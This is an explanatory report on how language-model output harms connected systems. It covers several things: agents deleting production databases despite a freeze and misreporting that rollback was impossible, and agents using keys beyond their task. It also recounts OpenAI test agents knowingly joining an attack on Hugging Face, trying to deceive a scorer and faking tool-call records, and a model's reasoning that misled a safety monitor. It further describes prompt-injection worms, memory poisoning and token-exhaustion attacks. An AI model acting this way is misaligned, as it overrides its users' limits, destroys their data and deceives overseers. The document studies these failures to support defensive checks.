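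The objection applies much less to software that runs generated code immediately. When a programmer at the shop writes an insecure page, there is usually time to test it before customers use it. LangChain's calculator ran the model's code within the same request, before anyone could read it. A model can also change the order database because it follows instructions in a customer's delivery note, which the shop's programmers wouldn't normally do.

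## Loss of availability through destructive actions and exhausted resources

A delivery note that gets the shop's assistant to change a customer's email address could also get it to delete the customer's orders. The shop would probably notice the deletion sooner, because its website and clerks need the orders all day. A model's output can stop a service by deleting or disabling something, or by using up computing time, storage or money. It can also leave the service running while customers don't get the answers they came for.

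The support assistant could do any of these. When orders get stuck, it might write a maintenance script that clears the wrong folder and takes the website down. In a milder example from OWASP, an extension with administrative functions receives a chatbot's unchecked reply and shuts down for maintenance. Commands that destroy nothing can also exhaust resources. If an email gets the assistant to look up the same order hundreds of times, other customers have to wait and the shop pays for every lookup.

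Withheld answers are harder to notice because the website and database still respond normally. If someone adds an instruction to the returns policy for the assistant to apologise and say nothing else, customers stop getting answers in nearly every case, because the assistant retrieves that page for almost all of them. The shop's own safeguards can have the same effect when a filter blocks a harmless question.

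### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. Fortune (2025) reports that he had put the system under a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent ran database commands anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's write access to the production database, which the live application used.

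The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version. He tried anyway and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. His posts announcing the loss and the recovery are both dated 18 July.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. The details of the freeze and the number of records come only from Lemkin, the customer. SFist (2025) reports that Masad offered him a refund. Replit began separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan changes. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of why it ran the commands, since it had also been wrong about the rollback.

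### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a coding agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found a mismatch in the login details and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It took an access key from an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

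PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but the key could also delete volumes. Crane says that Railway offered no narrower keys. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower keys existed but that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case a user changed their mind, while its API deleted them immediately. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

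The recent backups seemed to have disappeared with the database, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered everything. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, about three days after the deletion, and Tom's Hardware reproduces his announcement. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to its API. This is the best-documented case of 2026, because the customer and the host agree on the main events.

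### Amazon, December 2025

A 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, became public in February 2026. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters cite a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who said the engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

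Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It described a brief interruption to one cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions and said that no customer had asked about it. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems. It did not give a duration in its reply, so the 13-hour figure depends on the newspaper's sources.

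### Cases with weaker evidence

Many other reports depend on one person's account. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a user who asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition. One of its helper agents tried to clear temporary files, but a faulty command instead deleted 116 GB of personal files and projects over about 50 minutes. When the user tried to stop the deletion, the software reported that it had stopped, but the deletion continued. Claude Code then checked that the main folders still existed and concluded that nothing was wrong, although the folders were empty. The user never recovered most of the files.

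In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports another deletion, but in that case the professor recovered his files from Dropbox.

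In October 2026, a Swedish production company lost an entire edited season of a television show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper whose sources blame an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor". The backup system also failed, so the company has to re-edit the season from raw footage. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports that the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

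Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. According to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, the company examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and recorded real damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. Cyera sells data security products, and its count can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

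### Is a deletion a loss of integrity or of availability?

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) labels threats to language model systems by confidentiality, integrity or availability, but an unauthorised deletion is a loss of both integrity and availability.

A backup can restore a system's availability without restoring the integrity of its records. After Crane restored the old copy, most of the availability returned and the rental firms could use the software again, but three months of reservations were missing. Crane had to wait for Railway to recover them.

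Suppose the shop takes 240 orders a day, evenly spread, and backs up its database every night. A deletion at a random time would lose 120 orders on average and 240 at worst. With hourly backups, it would lose five on average and ten at worst. With an undo function that keeps deleted data for 48 hours, the shop would lose no existing orders if somebody noticed the deletion within that time. If the shop can restore everything in ten minutes, the choice of label matters little in practice.

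The assistant's account must not be able to delete the backups, or the same mistake could destroy them too. The engineers also need to have tested that they can restore the backups. Backups help less when a record is false than when it is missing. If a planted instruction changes one customer's email address, as in the attack on the job website, the shop may back up the false address for weeks before anyone notices.

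### Are these ordinary operating errors?

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same outage with any developer tool, or with no tool at all, and says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. The repairs partly support its argument. Replit separated two kinds of database, Railway added a delay, and Amazon added peer review, and these changes would all have been sensible before anyone used agents.

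Speed alone is a weak argument for the opposing view, because Railway's API would have deleted the volume just as quickly for a person. The deletion that took 50 minutes also did more lasting damage than the one that took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab argues more convincingly that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift as it works. An engineer fixing a login problem in a test system would be unlikely to take a key from an unrelated file and use it to delete a storage volume. PocketOS's key had always been too powerful, but this caused no known trouble while people used it only for domains. Abdelwahab also says that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going. The Replit case adds another difficulty, because a customer who believed the agent's statement about the rollback might have given up on data that was still there.

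Both companies have an interest in how these incidents are explained. Railway benefits if attention goes to the agent's behaviour, because its own API carried out a deletion. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits if attention goes to the engineer's permissions.

Amazon could be right about how often agents make mistakes and still have more outages. Suppose people and agents each make one disastrous mistake per 100,000 commands. An engineer who runs 50 commands a day will make one about every five and a half years, but ten agents each running 1,000 a day will together make one about every ten days.

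The shop can therefore treat these deletions as ordinary errors when deciding what to repair. It shouldn't assume that permissions that caused no trouble with human staff will be safe with an agent.

### How a short email can use a lot of computing

An attacker who can't get anything deleted could still run up the shop's bill. The simplest way is to get the model to write a very long answer, but developers usually limit the length of each answer. Repeated tool calls can cost much more, because each one leads to another model call with its own length limit, and the application normally resends the growing conversation each time.

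Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this growth. If the first prompt contains P tokens and each tool result adds T, the number of tokens the model reads over N calls is

N × P + (N(N − 1)/2) × T.

Suppose an attacker sends a shop's assistant a 200-token email that makes it keep checking an order until the application has called the model 30 times. The first prompt contains 2,000 tokens, including the email, and each order lookup adds 1,000 tokens to every later prompt. The model then reads 60,000 + 435,000 = 495,000 tokens. Amplification, the victim's resource use divided by the attacker's, is 495,000/200, or 2,475. Doubling the calls to 60 would nearly quadruple the total, to 1,890,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, the 30-call email costs the shop about $1, and a thousand such emails overnight cost about $1,000.

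An ordinary email might need two calls and 5,000 tokens. The attack uses 99 times as many tokens, and about 248 times as many as the first prompt alone. Researchers often publish ratios like these two instead of dividing by the attacker's own token use, so their figures are hard to compare.

### Measured factors

In 2025, researchers introduced OverThink, an attack that hides decoy problems in material the model reads. The model works on the decoys before it answers, and the user still gets a correct answer. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced this attack and compared it with their own, which uses a malicious tool. The tool keeps reporting that more steps remain and requires a long input at each one before it returns the correct result. Zhang and colleagues also used malicious tools, but theirs mainly returned oversized results that the application kept in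 the conversation.

| Attack | What the researchers compared | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| OverThink, as reproduced by Zhou and colleagues | Tokens written, against a normal run | 1.5 to 34 |
| Zhou and colleagues' tool | Tokens written, against a normal run | 66 to 658 |
| Zhang and colleagues' tools | Tokens read in a session, against the first call | Up to 14,293 |

The factor of 658 comes from Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens on average instead of 87. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other users' work on the same machines. Safety classifiers flagged the text less than 3% of the time, which is understandable because it contained nothing dangerous. But Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with prepared tool results, so a real product might behave differently.

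Zhang and colleagues measured usage reported by real model providers over 243 runs. Their most expensive session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with at most $0.025 for a normal one. This factor of 136 is far below 14,293, and a company would notice the bill only after many such sessions. They also cite Clawdrain, an attack that increased token use by only six to seven times on a realistic installation of the OpenClaw assistant.

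A spending limit prevents the worst bills but can itself cause an outage. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed. When Zhang and colleagues applied a fixed limit of $0.10 to 24 legitimate tasks, only 13 succeeded. With a limit that allowed more spending when the agent was making progress, 22 succeeded.

### Agents that trigger each other

Repeated calls can also start without an attacker. Suppose the shop's assistant answers suppliers' emails automatically and writes to one about a late delivery. The supplier's assistant replies, the shop's assistant thanks it, and the supplier's assistant answers the thanks. If they continued at one exchange a minute, they would complete 1,440 in a day, and each new prompt would include a longer thread until the thread no longer fitted in the context window.

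Automatic out-of-office replies have caused similar loops for decades, but those messages cost almost nothing to produce. The assistants' messages could differ every time, so a rule that stops identical replies wouldn't end the loop. Neither company's filter would block the messages, because each would be a polite answer to a genuine email.

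## How harmful output spreads from one system to the next

A loop of thank-you messages between two assistants ends as soon as somebody switches one of them off, but a message saved in an assistant's notes can still affect it after the conversation ends. Suppose a supplier's assistant writes that late deliveries no longer need approval for a refund, and a shop's assistant saves this in its notes. Even if a clerk closes the conversation, the shop's assistant will read the note again next week, when it will look like something the shop decided.

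Text generated by a model can remain after a conversation ends, whether in an agent's memory, a shared document, a software project's code repository, a published package or someone's inbox. Another model or program may then read it with no record of where it came from. The shop's assistant might reject an instruction in a stranger's email but follow the same instruction in its own summary of that email.

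### Persistence, relay and self-replication

Persistence means that harmful text stays somewhere a model or program will read it again. Two examples are the false note about refunds and, in the database experiment described earlier, the instructions planted in a job advertisement.

A system relays harmful text when it passes the text to another system, which acts on it. For example, a shop's AI assistant relays an attack if it copies a hostile link from a customer's email into a request to a warehouse, and the warehouse's assistant opens the link. The attack spreads no further unless the warehouse's assistant also forwards the link.

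Self-replicating text makes each recipient pass on a copy that can do the same to the next one. Computer worms have long spread this way from machine to machine, with no need for the attacker to act after the first infection.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) switched off an agent's permissions one at a time to distinguish how hostile text persists from how it spreads. When the agent couldn't send messages, the text stayed in its files but didn't reach other agents. Blocking file writes instead kept the text from persisting, though it could still reach other agents. An engineer who finds such text therefore has to delete the stored copies and find out which other agents received it.

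### A simple model of spread

Whether self-replicating text dies out depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R. For text that passes between agents,

R = recipients × chance of acceptance × chance of re-emission.

Acceptance means that a recipient takes up the hostile instruction, and re-emission means that an infected agent includes a working copy in what it sends. R is the average number of new cases each infected agent causes. With 8 recipients, a 25% chance of acceptance and a 40% chance of re-emission, R is 8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first case leads to an average of 0.8 new cases, those lead to 0.64, and so on. Because R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases including the first. If acceptance rises to 50%, R is 1.6 and the outbreak can grow. The tenth round alone would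 then average about 110 new cases.

Even with R at 1.6, many outbreaks end early by chance. If each infected agent sends the text either to all eight recipients or to none, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out about 72% of the time. If the agent includes or omits the text separately for each recipient, the outbreak dies out only about 30% of the time.

The model assumes that all agents have the same chances of accepting and re-emitting the text, that these chances are independent, and that they don't change as the text is copied. It also assumes that no recipient has received the text before, which soon stops being true in a small company, where the same few people write to each other repeatedly.

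The number of recipients includes every agent that a compromised agent writes to before someone cleans it up. An agent that writes to eight new agents a day for a week has 56 recipients instead of eight, which raises R from 0.8 to 5.6. An outbreak that would have died out can therefore grow if agents stay compromised for longer.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated self-replicating text on email assistants that use retrieval. They called their attack Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It worked in four steps:

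1. The attacker sent an email containing hostile instructions, and the victim's assistant stored it with the other mail.
2. When the assistant later drafted a message, it retrieved the stored email as background.
3. The model followed the instructions, copying them into the new message along with private details from its prompt.
4. The recipient's assistant stored that message, and the cycle could begin again.

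The researchers tested the attack on 2,000 public emails from 20 employees of the collapsed energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant in one configuration. At that rate, an assistant that wrote to six unaffected assistants would infect 1.2 of them on average, just enough for the text to keep spreading.

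Like EchoLeak, Morris II was a "zero-click" attack that still depended on retrieval, so a hostile email has no effect unless the assistant retrieves it. The review concludes that the study showed such a worm is feasible but did not observe one spreading uncontrolled on public email systems. The study is also more than two years old, and newer models resist prompt injection better.

### Agents that infect other agents

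Newer experiments use agents with more lasting memory and more powerful tools. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that loads its operating rules from plain-text files each time it starts. An infected agent tried to get another agent in a shared chat to add hostile instructions to those files. Under these instructions, the second agent would carry out a harmful task at every start and pass the instructions on to others in the chat.

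The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models in an isolated network. They counted a trial as successful only if the hostile text stayed in the victim's files, the harmful task ran after a restart, and the victim then included the text in a reply to an ordinary message. 63% of the trials succeeded. The last column of the table multiplies each model's final success rate by five, the assumed number of recipients.

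| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts | R with five recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

Repeated attempts raised R substantially. With only one attempt per recipient, R for Kimi K2.5 would be 1.1, barely enough for the text to spread.

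The attack's success rate also depended on how the infected agent passed it on. It succeeded in 51% of trials when the agent shared a link to a web page, 55% when it sent the text in the chat, and 82% when it recommended a hostile skill, a downloadable set of instructions that gives an agent a new ability. Even Kimi K2.5, the most resistant model overall, failed in 53% of the trials with skills.

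The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 steps and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, because every victim received the same file. Chains that relied on the agents to retype the text averaged 3.0. The wording became vaguer with each copy, and an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a colleague. The simple model's assumption that the chance of acceptance stays constant is therefore wrong when agents rewrite what they pass on.

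Zhang and colleagues project that the text would eventually infect about 95% or more of 40,000 OpenClaw agents if their owners cleaned up 5% of the infected ones in each round of contact. This projection is the least convincing part of the study because it gives every agent five contacts per round and lets infection spread evenly through the whole population, whereas most real agents probably deal with the same few people and programs. The trials also used default settings and a quiet chat with no people in it. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, since agents would have other messages to attend to and somebody might notice the strange requests.

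Their calculation may be too low in one respect, though, because it counts only trials in which the harmful task ran, and the text can spread even when the task doesn't run. When the researchers restricted the commands that agents could run, none of the harmful tasks ran, but the victim still passed the text on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% before the restriction. An owner who checked only for damage would not notice that those agents were spreading the text.

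An adapted version of the attack also succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, which has a separate codebase and scans skills before installing them. Zha and Wang got hostile text to spread through three agents in a row in each of three frameworks, and from one framework to another. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the text to an agent that could run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. Their attack worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both are old, small models. They have also withheld many measurements while the frameworks' developers work on fixes.

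### Poisoned memory

Harmful text doesn't have to replicate to do damage long after an attack. Narayan, Singh and Baskar (2026), in *The Chronos Vulnerability*, a survey of attacks on agents' memory, point out that an ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, while a poisoned memory can take effect weeks or months later. They summarise three attacks:

- AgentPoison corrupted an agent by poisoning less than 0.1% of its stored data.
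- MINJA required no access to the storage. An ordinary user held conversations that led the agent to save false reasoning, which it later retrieved as an example to follow.
- MemoryGraft planted false memories through harmless-looking documentation, such as the introductory file of a software project.

MINJA is the most relevant attack for the shop because anyone can write to the shop's assistant. The attack can harm other customers only if the assistant uses one memory for all of them. With separate memories, a customer could mislead the assistant only about their own orders.

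The survey gives no success rates for MINJA or MemoryGraft, and it reports no measurements of its own to support its claim that an agent will defend a false memory against correction. The restart tests in *AgentWorm* offer more direct evidence, although they involve files of operating rules rather than searchable memories. In all 90 trials, the hostile text was still in the agent's files after five restarts. The agents acted on it in 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route, and none removed it.

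Where a framework puts stored text in the prompt also seems to affect how often models follow it. Zha and Wang found 31 files and similar places that an agent could write to and that the framework would later load into a prompt, 26 into the user's turn and five into the system prompt. The models followed hostile text more often when it was in the user's turn, even though developers train models to rank the system prompt higher. They suggest that models treat the user's turn as a direct request and the system prompt as background, and that text just before the answer has more influence. Zha and Wang describe the two rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the effect is unclear.

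### Worms that carry a model with them

All of these attacks spread as text and need somebody else's agent to act on it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead built a traditional worm, a program that copies itself between machines, but used a language model to choose its attacks. The model had open weights and was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed another copy of the model there, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

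The researchers ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

The worm runs the commands the model writes, so the model's output causes system harm on every machine the worm attacks. Refusals by commercial models would not help. The researchers deliberately gave the machines common weaknesses, so the 61.8% figure doesn't show how far the worm would get in a well-maintained network. The paper is still under peer review.

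None of these experiments took place on public systems. Neither the worm studies nor the incident reports that METR and Anthropic published in 2026 document self-replicating text spreading outside a laboratory. Such spread could have happened unnoticed, because infected assistants could send ordinary-looking messages through many companies' systems, and nobody monitors all of them. The two best-documented real cases of 2026 involved relay and persistence.

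### The package that Mythos 5 published

In a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most people get Python software. Anthropic reports that the model published three versions and that 15 real systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, the package was available for about an hour, and the system that leaked the details was the security company's scanner. If the scanner was running new packages to check them for malware, that check exposed the company to the attack.

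The package passed from a model to a registry and then to 15 machines that had nothing to do with the test. As with the invented package names described earlier, the victims' software installed code from a source it normally trusted. But Anthropic's account contains no evidence that the package copied itself to other machines.

Anthropic's partner had built the test, a fictional exercise in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

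Anthropic's explanation of the model's behaviour has changed. On 30 July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's first account, that the model believed the package was part of a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its strong claim that the model believed it was in a simulation. It now attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

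Newer models do better but still fail. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing roughly 30% of the time. Because this version really was a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real situations.

The assessment also describes a case in which one model's text misled another. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that judged only the published package would not have had that reasoning in its prompt.

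### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents relayed text on a much larger scale in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the days when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, which did not keep its users apart. Some agents had been given impossible tasks by accident. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages in the store, and within hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files,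 and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Much of this work rested on the mistaken belief that the scoring software would read the agents' transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents had quickly found a way to calculate the secret that each task asked for, but they didn't use it because of this belief. The agent that started the board passed the belief on to a newcomer, which then coordinated hundreds of others in attempts to deceive the scoring software. The false statement remained on the board after the conversation that produced it had ended, and it influenced the work of agents that arrived later.

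The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those attempts. The agents hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them posted working Hugging Face login details it had found exposed on the internet. The next morning, it found that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server disclose unrelated data. After another agent reproduced this and posted the result, hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in. By the afternoon they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

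More than 90% of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's work and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

The simple spread model fits this case badly. Unlike an email, which has a fixed number of recipients, a post on a shared board can reach every agent that checks the board, including those that start days later. OpenAI also launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the growth didn't come only from agents recruiting each other. The agents wrote new messages in pursuit of a goal that many of them already had, rather than spreading self-replicating text like that of Morris II.

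A technique for faking the recorded results of tool calls also spread through the board. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases it saw were small tests, but they mean that investigators can't assume every line of such a record is accurate.

METR's account is the most detailed available, but its three investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI chose the period to investigate and could remove confidential details, though METR says it noted any important removals. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI also reported that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were outside METR's investigation.

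### Hostile skills, tool servers and project files

An attacker can also publish hostile instructions and wait for agents to read them. Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Among the flagged servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, 22% contained prompt injection or hostile tool descriptions, and 16% contained code that ran on installation or loading. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills.

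These figures come from a vendor, and the percentages for prompt injection and installed code cover only components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious. Without the number of flagged components, the percentages don't show how likely a randomly chosen skill is to be hostile. But they suggest that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss many hostile skills, because the harmful instructions are written in ordinary language and the agent already has the permissions to carry them out.

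Checking for changes between versions wouldn't help much either. According to Ox, 82% of the hostile tool servers were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with. The count also includes a 67% figure for servers that run on their publisher's machines, where a customer can't verify the code or see when it changes.

Instruction files in software projects carry a similar risk. Many coding assistants read such a file before they start work, and anyone who can edit the project can edit the file. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which hostile text persisted in code repositories and spread through them from one coding assistant to another. If one of the shop's engineers opened an infected project, the assistant could copy the text into the shop's own code. Every colleague who later downloaded that code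 would also receive the text, from a source that they and their assistants had good reason to trust.

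## Checks between the model and the systems it feeds

Engineers have never been able to trust what visitors type into a website, so they already have ways to handle untrusted text. The same methods work for a model's output, which is just as untrusted, even if the company owns the model and an employee made the request. In the shop, that means putting a check in front of the browser, the mail system, the order database and the command shell.

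### Checking the form of the text

A browser treats some characters as markup. An angle bracket, for example, may open a formatting instruction or a script. Output encoding, also called escaping, replaces each of these characters with a code so that the browser displays the character instead of treating it as markup. Other systems that receive the model's output have different special characters, so OWASP recommends encoding text for the specific place where it will end up. Text that is safe in the body of a page can still be dangerous inside a link's address.

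Encoding stops scripts, but it also removes formatting. If the shop wants bold text and clickable links in its replies, its software has to let some markup through, and a permitted link can leak data. Encoding also doesn't prevent false or insulting replies.

For the database, OWASP recommends the parameterised queries described earlier. These work only if an engineer has written the SQL in advance, with gaps for the values, but the shop's assistant currently writes whole queries. The engineers would have to replace these with a short list of prepared operations, such as finding an order or marking it as refunded, and let the model choose one and fill in the values. No output could then delete a table, because no operation on the list does that. The assistant could still pick the wrong order, and it could no longer answer questions the engineers hadn't anticipated.

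Software can also check a tool call against a fixed format. A refund call might need an eight-digit order number, a positive amount and a reason from a list. This check rejects garbled calls and stray commands, but how much else it catches depends on how strictly the format is written. All 1,856 MCP tools that Shi and colleagues examined declared a format for their inputs. The web-page converter described earlier, which attackers could use to fetch private pages, had a format that only required the address to be text, so a hostile address would pass.

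### Checking authority

A refund request can pass every format check even when the customer has no right to a refund. As with the unchecked order lookup, the software should carry out each action with the customer's rights instead of the assistant's, so that the assistant can't act as a confused deputy.

Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so the shop has to verify the sender before it grants them a customer's rights.

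Least privilege limits the damage from harmful output that the other checks miss. The assistant needs to read orders and record refunds, but it has no reason to change prices or open the staff folder, so its account shouldn't have permission to do either. But the assistant must keep the permissions its job requires, and those are enough to record a false refund.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

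Sandboxes suit code that nobody can check in advance, like a program that calculates a shop's average refund for March. The shop's software copies the order table into the sandbox, runs the program there and retrieves the answer. Hostile code can damage only the copy. The sandbox doesn't check whether the average is right, so it offers no protection if the shop's software acts on a wrong answer.

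Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes safeguards in the company's programming agent, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Engineers have to configure each new capability, and a task that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatically approving every action inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

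Restrictions on outgoing connections limit where data can go. A script that restarts the dispatch service doesn't need the internet, so the shop can block its access completely. The browser and the mail system need some access, so the engineers can list permitted destinations for them. Such a list fails if a permitted destination passes the data on, as Microsoft's own services did in ReLeak.

### When a permitted action is the wrong one

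*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that all of these checks could miss. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file is wrong only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

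To detect this, software has to track where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues record the ancestry, L, of everything the agent creates. If the agent makes a file z from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The file inherits the ancestry of every input, even if the agent used only part of that input. Because report.csv descends from the raw rows, the software can check it against the user's restriction. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

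Several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. In a test reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the software limited only the size of each payment. A limit on the total stopped the attack every time.

An agent can also overstep when no attacker is involved. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Some agents look for another route after a person denies a request. This is useful if the person objected only to one particular file, but annoying or even harmful if they objected to the whole idea.

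### Applying the checks to the shop's four outputs

| Output | Checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reply as a web page | Encode the text, remove outside images and links, restrict where the page can load from | A false answer, or private data in plain view |
| Reply as an email | Take the recipient from the verified order, send plain text | A misleading message to the right customer |
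| Query or update | Offer prepared operations, apply the customer's own rights, cap refunds | A false refund within the cap |
| Command | Offer a menu of approved scripts, run them with few permissions and no internet access | The right script at the wrong time |

These checks prevent the worst outcomes. The assistant can't delete the order table, send one customer's record to a stranger's server or run an attacker's program. The remaining risks are mostly harmful content and small abuses of actions the assistant must be able to take.

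The shop can work out in advance the most it could lose to false refunds. Suppose it lets the assistant refund up to $40 per order and $400 a day in total. An attacker can take at most $400 a day, whether the shop receives ten hostile emails or 50,000. With only the $40 limit, a thousand successful emails would cost the shop $40,000. However, an attacker who uses up the daily cap by lunchtime leaves genuine customers waiting for a clerk.

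### Do people read what they approve?

The system can ask a person to approve a refund above the limit. Many agents already ask before they run a command or change a file. How much this helps depends on whether the person reads the request, and the evidence suggests that people often don't.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That alone doesn't show that they are careless, since most commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they can evidently be critical when they have something substantial to read.

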